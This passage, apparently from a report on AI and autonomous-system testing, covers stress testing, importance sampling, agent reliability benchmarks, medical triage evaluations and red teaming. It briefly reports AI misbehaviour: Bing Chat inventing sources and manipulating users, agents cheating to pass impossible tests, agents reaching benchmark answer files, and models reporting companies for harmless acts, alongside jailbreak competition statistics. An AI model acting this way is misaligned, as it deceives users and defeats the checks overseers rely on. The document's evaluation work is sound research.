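A tester who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous has to find them first. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Probability matters because a search can nearly always find some crash, such as one where an oncoming car swerves across the road too late for any driver to avoid it.

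They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search gives each simulated encounter a score, which is the sum of these rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

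Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in situation $s_t$. The penalty $-d$ guides the search before it has found any failure, because a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. The logarithms give likelier failures higher scores. Three disturbances with a probability of one in ten each add up to −6.9, while one disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000 scores −9.2, so the three together score higher.

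The search works as follows:

1. Draw a starting position for the aircraft and keep it fixed.
2. At each step of the encounter, choose a seed, a number that determines the simulator's random draws. In these tests, the seed determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.
3. Choose between seeds already tried at this point by taking the one with the highest $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the average score that followed the seed, $N$ is the number of visits to this point, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and $c$ sets how much the search favours seeds it has rarely tried. From time to time, add a new seed.
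4. On reaching a point that the search has not visited before, finish the encounter with random seeds.
5. Use the final score to update $Q$ for each seed chosen along the way.
6. Repeat, and keep the sequence with the best score. Anyone can replay the failure by entering the same seeds.

The search does not need access to the software's inner workings. Lee and colleagues used it to test ACAS X with only a compiled copy from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

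With 2,000 repetitions for each starting position, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In several of these, the aircraft exchanged messages in pairs to settle which would climb and which would descend, and all three received conflicting messages. They then held the same climb rate while flying towards each other. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

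The search was trying to cause failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later prototype had a near-collision in 0.017% of about 6 million simulated encounters from the same traffic model. The other 82 encounters in the search were not necessarily safe. Lee and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, a failure may be impossible from that starting position or the search may have missed it.

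A variation of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. This can reveal faults in a system that performs better on average. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, from 2,700 starting positions. They found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and, in a separate search for the reverse, 22 from which only TCAS failed. In one of the 10 ACAS X failures, it gave its instruction later than TCAS. ACAS X's later alerts spare pilots unnecessary warnings but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

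The simulator's sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a failure caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert real pilots to nearby traffic. Some of the failures it produced, in which a pilot suddenly steered towards another aircraft, would therefore be rarer in practice than in the simulation.

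### Dense reinforcement learning for driverless cars

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate the overall failure rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance sampling to do that. They trained the simulated traffic around a driverless car to create danger at well-chosen moments:

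1. Use recorded driving to estimate how likely a human driver is to brake, accelerate or change lanes in each situation. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car draws one of 33 manoeuvres from these probabilities.
2. At each moment, check whether the tested car could crash within about a second, and which nearby car poses the greatest threat.
3. If there is a threat, let a neural network set the probability that this one car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Every other car continues to behave naturally.
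4. Weight each crash by the product, over all the steps of the trip, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by the probability with which the simulator drew it.
5. Train the network to make the resulting crash rate vary as little as possible from one set of tests to the next.

"Dense" describes the training data. At most moments, nothing that another car does would change the tested car's chance of crashing, so the network learns nothing from them. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments and joined the remaining ones together. In a trial in which the network only tried to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, but the same algorithm failed to learn from the full data.

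The main simulation put a driverless car on a two-lane highway for 400 metres at a time. The car crashed 1.6 times in 10 million tests with natural traffic and 3.2 times in 1,000 with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, would take about 190 million tests with natural traffic. With trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of tests fell by a smaller factor than the crash rate rose because the weights vary widely. By these figures, the estimate needed about 290 weighted crashes, compared with 30 unweighted ones.

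When the network learned from crashes it had caused under its current settings, the estimated crash rate came out too low. A kind of crash that the network never causes cannot count against it, so the training can reward it for avoiding crashes that are difficult to evaluate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

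They also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million for natural traffic. These tests produced the paper's highest reported speed-up, about 100,000 times. Even 10,000 laps were too many for a university group, so the researchers used a simpler model of traffic on the tracks, which makes the figure of 2,100 a better guide to realistic traffic.

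### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also used importance sampling on language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular token next. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

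"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal values, which is related to the way Jones and colleagues extended a fitted line. The importance sampling methods changed the input text to favour whatever pushed the model towards the target token, then weighted the results to correct for the change. The better extrapolation method split each recorded internal state into two parts and recombined the parts in every possible pairing, which turned 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

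Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a given output would be practically impossible, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. Their tests were also artificial. Each input token was independent of the others, unlike in real text, and a failure meant outputting a single token, which a developer could block.

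Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten each, for example, have a combined probability of one in a billion. On similar small models, their method often scored better than the best extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method could score better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

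Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied full answers from larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but to 74% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. To estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal values to create an unsafe version, sampled its answers, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

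### When the simulator or the failure measure is wrong

Every search depends on how well the simulator matches reality. A simulator that is too easy a test hides real failures and gives developers false confidence, while one that is too harsh or wrong leads engineers to spend time on failures that would never occur. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in simulation only partly carry over to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can disagree about the same driving system.

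In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) looked for the cause of such differences by running hundreds of matched tests with a small robot car on indoor tracks. They compared a full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its real camera and depth images, and a fully real set-up. The full simulation understated how much real driving varies. Differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Only the tests with virtual obstacles in real images reproduced the real failures.

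This is a reason for caution about Feng and colleagues' track tests, in which the real car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors. The tests therefore measured how well the car drove when it knew where the other vehicles were. Results from a robot car in a room are only weak evidence about a full-size car on a highway, but they suggest that the track tests left out an important source of failures.

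Feng and colleagues also describe six layers of a complete driving scenario, but their simulations mainly varied two of them, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. They largely left road signs and rules, temporary changes, weather, and digital information such as radio messages for later work. Searching that simulator would not have found the backlog in San Francisco's blackout. A simple model of cars waiting for remote staff might have found it, but only if someone had thought to include the staff.

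The failure measure is just as important as the simulator. A search that rewards only crashes will miss a car that stops safely but blocks an ambulance. A measure can also count safe behavior as failure. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 attempts per request it will have flagged at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. For one model, Olmo-3-7B, the actual judge flagged answers to only 18% of requests, so it wrongly flagged at most about one safe answer in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the judge may make more mistakes on some models than on others.

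### Checking a simulator against road data

Developers can reply that they can compare a simulator with real roads instead of taking it on trust. The University of Michigan's simulations, for example, use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record each road user's type, speed and direction, according to CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the university. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, describes a demanding standard from earlier work on traffic simulation. Under that standard, simulated traffic must match real traffic in its speeds, following distances, yielding and near misses, and in the rate, type and severity of its crashes.

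Comparing simulations with recordings works well for common behaviour. If simulated drivers follow each other too closely or never give way, a few days of recordings will reveal it. But a match between simulated and real inputs is weaker evidence that test results will match. Simulated rain can look right to a person and still affect a car's cameras differently from real rain, so *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* also examines whether simulated images reduce recognition as much as real ones.

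Few studies check every stage from sensing to safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) used measures from more than one of four groups: what the car senses, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 may not show which differences between simulation and reality would change a test's result.

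The mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described also limits checks on rare events. If a type of crash makes up 1% of reported crashes, measuring its rate to within 20% takes about 5 billion miles of human driving. Road data can therefore be used to confirm that a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic and common crashes accurately, but there may be too few real cases of the rarest crashes for a comparison.

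## Tests that change one condition at a time

A search through a simulator may end with a crash and a long list of events that preceded it, any of which could be the cause. Controlled tests are better at finding causes. The tester keeps the task the same, changes one condition and compares the results. For example, to learn whether handwriting causes an invoice reader's errors, a tester could copy 100 printed invoices by hand and run the reader on both sets. Handwritten invoices from real suppliers would be a worse test because they may also be creased, badly photographed or oddly laid out, and the tester could not tell which condition caused the errors.

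A controlled test measures how much difference a condition makes when it occurs. It cannot show how often the product will fail in use, because the tester decides how often each condition occurs.

### Running the same task again

AI agents often get different results on the same task when nothing has changed. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports two identical runs of GPT-5 mini on 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result, with about 24 new passes and 24 new failures. If the testers had reworded the instructions between the runs, they might have blamed the rewording for all 24 new failures.

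A fair comparison needs several runs in each condition. Comparing the runs task by task also helps, because the average can stay the same while performance on individual tasks improves or declines. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with paired statistical tests.

Repeated runs give two measures of success. One, written pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. The other, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the second measure for customer service agents, since a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

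$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ chance of succeeding eight times in a row. But an agent can also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth:

| | One run | At least once in eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
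| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two rows correspond to the scattershot and print-only invoice programs described earlier. Any other agent with a 90% average falls between them, so its score for eight successes in a row measures how concentrated its failures are in particular tasks.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's shop tasks, and succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of the tasks. The second figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

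Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A run succeeded only if the company's records ended up exactly right, with nothing missing or extra. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, and its success rate on the rest averaged 36%.

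Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single runs, only 15 points behind Opus 5, but it completed just 10.9% of the tasks all 20 times. It completed 89.4% at least once, so for 78% of the tasks the result depended on the run, and on those it succeeded about half the time. The simulated customers in this test were cooperative and never changed their goal, so the variation appeared under easy conditions. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed some records, so a customer might have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

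*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) has agents make a chain of decisions about data and attempt each task three times. In results from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three on each task in one group. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not get a single task right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. Retrying would not have helped most of these agents much.

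### Fifteen models with reworded instructions and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues ran the widest controlled test of agents, covering 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and run code. In τ-bench, an agent changes and cancels bookings for simulated airline customers under a written policy. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

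They ran each task under four kinds of condition:

- The original instruction, five times.
- Five paraphrases of the instruction, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Faults in the agent's tools, such as timeouts and server errors, which the test software introduced into 20% of tool calls.
- New formats for the same data, such as renamed fields or dates in a different style.

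The first condition gives a score for outcome consistency, where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, because its runs would sometimes agree by luck.

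The other three conditions each give a robustness score:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the changed condition}}{\text{accuracy under the original condition}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9 (72/80). The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under the changed condition.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' results page, gives the scores for each of the 15 agents. They kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, and lost noticeably more when the instructions changed:

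| Changed condition | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score | Agents scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 12 of 15 |
| Data formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 2 of 15 |

Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that an agent can try again after a timeout because it receives an error message, but nothing alerts it when it misreads an instruction, so it carries on with the wrong task. The paraphrases did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench, where the airline's tools allow only a few kinds of action. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a different web search and get further from the answer with each step.

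The evidence for both halves of this finding is weaker than it looks in the table. According to the paper's outline of the test software, the software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent saw an error only if all three retries failed, which happens for 10.5% of faulty calls. At the 20% fault rate, an agent would therefore see an error on about 2% of its calls, or in about one in five tasks if each task takes ten calls. The software's retries may account for most of the agents' apparent skill at handling faults.

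The paraphrases have a different problem because rewording can change the task. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the information, and an automatic step removed formatting debris and very short results. A doctor who checked 60 rewritten medical cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues rejected eight because the new wording had altered the content or the apparent urgency. If GPT-4o made similar mistakes, some of the 14% average loss came from agents that correctly followed a changed instruction.

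### Why reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that two years of progress raised accuracy a lot but reliability only a little. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare but severe harm. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay similar. The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and predictability measures how well these ratings match its results.

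Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker listed no newer models, so it had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The results from *DMAIC-Bench* and Li and colleagues cover those models, but only for repeated runs.

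Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scoring. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and one that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose. The weakest agent on the tracker gets 17% of tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. Since even that agent scores 0.69 for reliability, better ones have little room to improve. Between that agent and the most reliable one, errors fall from 83% to 25%, a drop of 70%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a drop of 58%. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but the gap is much smaller.

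The separate measures are more informative than the overall score. Newer models' confidence is closer to their true average success rate, but on GAIA it has not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

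These figures differ from those in earlier reports because the researchers corrected them after the first draft. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of that draft, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. The corrected scores run from 55% to 87%. The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to the GAIA benchmark from a file on the test computer or from websites that had copied them, and they blocked access to both before the final tests.

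In the same summary, they give two reasons they could be wrong. Reliability may stop mattering if accuracy becomes high enough, though they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999%. They also note that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

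Their measures have begun to influence proposals for industry. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs and most of the same measures. It keeps the scores separate instead of averaging them, so good robustness cannot make up for poor consistency. It also recommends that firms set minimum scores before testing, so they cannot lower their standards after seeing the results.

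### Sixteen versions of each patient

The test of ChatGPT Health's advice on 60 written cases also used controlled changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues made 16 versions of each case, covering every combination of two races, two genders, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message played down the symptoms. This let them measure the effect of each factor while the others balanced out.

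Epocrates' *chatgpt under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, reports that playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7. If the assistant had a 10% chance of giving the less urgent advice before, this would raise it to about 57%. Many patients and relatives do play down symptoms, so the condition is realistic as well as difficult. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in those cases.

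The assistant got 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies right. The paper's abstract gives these figures in a sentence about failures, so they are easy to misread as error rates. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the assistant rated 65% of non-urgent cases too urgent and 52% of emergencies not urgent enough. Overrating urgency was the more common error, though sending people with minor complaints to a doctor is less dangerous than underrating an emergency.

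In at least one case, described by DHInsights, the assistant wrongly recommended waiting when a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, even though its explanation mentioned the danger. A test that scored only the explanation would have passed this answer, and a patient who read it would have had to choose between the explanation and the recommendation.

The 52% is 33 errors in 64 answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 28 of those errors concerned asthma. The doctor who audited their study did not agree that the asthma case had to be an emergency, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. If that doctor is right, most of the errors were defensible advice to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Three doctors had set the original labels, so the disagreement shows that the boundary is unclear, but not which side is correct.

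The replication also illustrates a weakness of changing only one condition. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 cases to six leading models in two wordings, the original clinical one and a version in a patient's own style. The models replied either with a letter from A to D or in their own words. The table gives the share of answers to the four emergencies that understated the urgency:

| | Reply with a letter | Reply in own words |
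|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

Each change alone raised the error rate, and both together raised it most. Over all 60 cases, the reply format changed accuracy by about one percentage point with the original wording, but with the patient's wording, free-text replies scored 78.7% and letter replies 84.4%. A tester who varied the format only with the original wording would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

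The low scores for free text do not necessarily mean worse advice. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet reported, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". A judge had to reduce each of these answers to one letter, and usually chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A real patient could check their glucose and write back, but the test ended after one reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient answers, which would let the model ask questions before giving advice.

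AI models may also perform worse with real patients. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study, in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misunderstood the reply, and the model sometimes focused too much on a single term. So a test that uses complete, well-organised cases can understate the risk, even if its scoring exaggerates it.

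OpenAI said it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*, a news summary. In July 2026 the company announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). The original study tested the product launched in January, and the replication tested general models without the health product's settings, so their results may not apply to what patients use now. But some newer models still underrated respiratory cases, which is evidence that the problem persists.

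Patients cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases and stated their confidence in each rating. They understated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, always with high confidence. But they reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers, so all 23 errors would have had high confidence about 36% of the time even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

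### Long conversations

Most of these tests end after one request or a few minutes of work. Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found in February 2023 that a chatbot can behave differently after a long conversation. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, it invented facts and sources, became hostile or told users it had feelings for them, and urged one man to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five replies. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

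These are good reasons to believe that the problem exists, since a company has little motive to invent a weakness in its own product. They are weak evidence of its size, because long conversations differ from short ones in several ways. They contain more replies, any of which could be harmful. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 0.5% in a conversation of five replies and 18% in one of 200, even if the chance per reply never rises. People who write 200 messages also differ from those who write five. Some are in distress, and some are trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

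A controlled test would place the same request at the end of short and long conversations and compare how often the model handles it badly. To separate the effect of length from that of subject, the tester could fill some long conversations with harmless talk and others with gradually more troubling talk. If only the troubling talk raised the failure rate, the company would do better to watch for the change of subject than to limit the length.

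Tests of longer tasks offer some indirect evidence. GAIA's easiest questions take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model was less accurate on the harder questions, and that the cost of most models varied more between runs. Some models became more consistent, partly because a model that nearly always fails is consistent, while others became less so. The harder questions also need more reasoning and tools, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Other studies vary the length of tasks, but *Beyond pass@1* points out that two of the best known do not analyse how results vary between runs.

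In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues listed reliability over sessions of hours or days as an open research question. Existing tests last minutes, and longer ones need persistent simulated environments, realistic interruptions and a way to score partial success. Until such tests exist, a model's good score on single requests is weak evidence that it will stay reliable through a long session.

### Record-breaking weather

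Researchers can't create a record heatwave for a test, but they can have forecasting models predict past weather and compare their forecasts for record-breaking days with those for ordinary days. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heat, cold and wind. For 2020 alone, the researchers identified about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records in different places and seasons, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

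They compared three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily forecasting. HRES serves as a control because record days might be harder for any model to forecast, so a larger error on those days would not by itself show a weakness of AI.

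AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* reports that AI models do better than physics-based ones in typical conditions, but that the physics-based model HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew the further a record exceeded the old one. We would expect this from models that have learned from past weather and cannot extend what they learned to anything more extreme.

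But the same pattern could arise because forecasts of the average look too mild on days that turn out extreme, the scoring problem raised in *Beyond the record*. Developers usually train these models to keep their average error small, which pushes them towards such forecasts. HRES also gives a single forecast, but it simulates one possible course of the weather instead of averaging over many, so the problem affects it less. The study therefore establishes that these AI models give poorer single forecasts of records, but it is weaker evidence that they fail because records are unfamiliar.

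Results for individual events are mixed. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cited studies in which AI models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES but forecast their strength worse than physics-based models did. AI models also did well on the 2021 North American winter storm but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. "Extreme weather" is too broad a condition to support a single conclusion about how well AI models perform, as "emergencies" was for ChatGPT Health.

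KIT (2026), a press release from Zhang and colleagues' university, suggests that developers could add simulated extremes to the training data, use training methods from extreme value statistics, or combine AI with physics. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but AI models that produce many forecasts side by side have since matched statistically corrected physics forecasts on heat records. As of late 2026, the evidence supports using those newer models for record heat. Forecasters who rely on an older single-forecast model still have good reason to check it against a physics-based one when a record looks possible.

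## Adversarial and hypothetical scenarios for chatbots and agents

In an adversarial test, a person or program searches for inputs that make the product fail. This search can find conditions that controlled tests miss, because controlled tests cover only conditions that someone has thought of.

### How a poor player beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022 KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was much stronger than the best human players. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo until it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacker did not play Go well, but it won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones.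 One of the researchers learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and it probably saw few such rings because neither side had a reason to build one. An estimate based on its games against ordinary opponents would have put the failure rate near zero, but an opponent who knew the trick could cause the failure in almost every game.

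The weakness was hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three attempts. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it, and built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these repairs stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against the three repaired programs won 91%, 81% and 78% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

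A developer who tested a fix only against the old attack could have concluded that the problem was solved. However, the attackers could practise as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, an advantage that a product's maker can limit.

### Where the scenarios come from

Language models accept far more kinds of input than a Go program, so testers have to decide where to search. Many start with a red team, a group of people who try to make the product misbehave. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions with prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and that 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, but they averaged 133 successes each, so a few skilled people or reusable attacks probably account for much of the total.

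In a competition in November 2026, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even against the most resistant model, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Language models can also write the scenarios, which is much cheaper. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Other testers build scenarios by combining a few factors. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course project, tested four models on 24 versions of a simple sorting task. The versions differed in how hard the task was, whether the agent faced a threat, and whether the instructions prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, agents often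 cheated to pass the tests, even when the instructions prohibited it.

In automated audits, models run the tests and score the results. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, the tester supplies short descriptions of scenarios. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for a range of unwanted behaviours. With Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, the tester describes a single behaviour. Models then write many scenarios that might bring it out, and measure how often it appears. Petri is therefore better for exploring, while Bloom is better for measuring a behaviour the tester already suspects.

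An early trial of Petri showed that a test scenario can reveal a problem its writer was not looking for. Some models tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to a story that resembled a scandal without checking whether anyone was being hurt.

### Choosing the cases on which models disagree

A tester with hundreds of thousands of scenarios still has to decide which ones to read. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to choose. They were looking for faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. If a specification is clear, models trained on it should answer alike. Their method works as follows:

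1. Start with a list of 3,307 values, such as honesty or business success, that a Claude model had expressed in real conversations.
2. Pair the values, and have a model write requests in which serving one value means giving up some of the other. Add versions in which the user already leans towards one side. This produced more than 300,000 scenarios.
3. Collect answers from twelve leading models.
4. Score each answer from 0 to 6 on each of the two values, where 0 means that it strongly opposes the value and 6 that it strongly favours it.
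5. For each value, calculate the standard deviation of the twelve scores, which measures how far apart they are. Use the larger of the two as the scenario's disagreement score.
6. Read the scenarios with the highest scores first.

If six models score 1 on a value and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. If eleven score 5 and one scores 1, it is about 1.1, and if all twelve score 5, it is 0.

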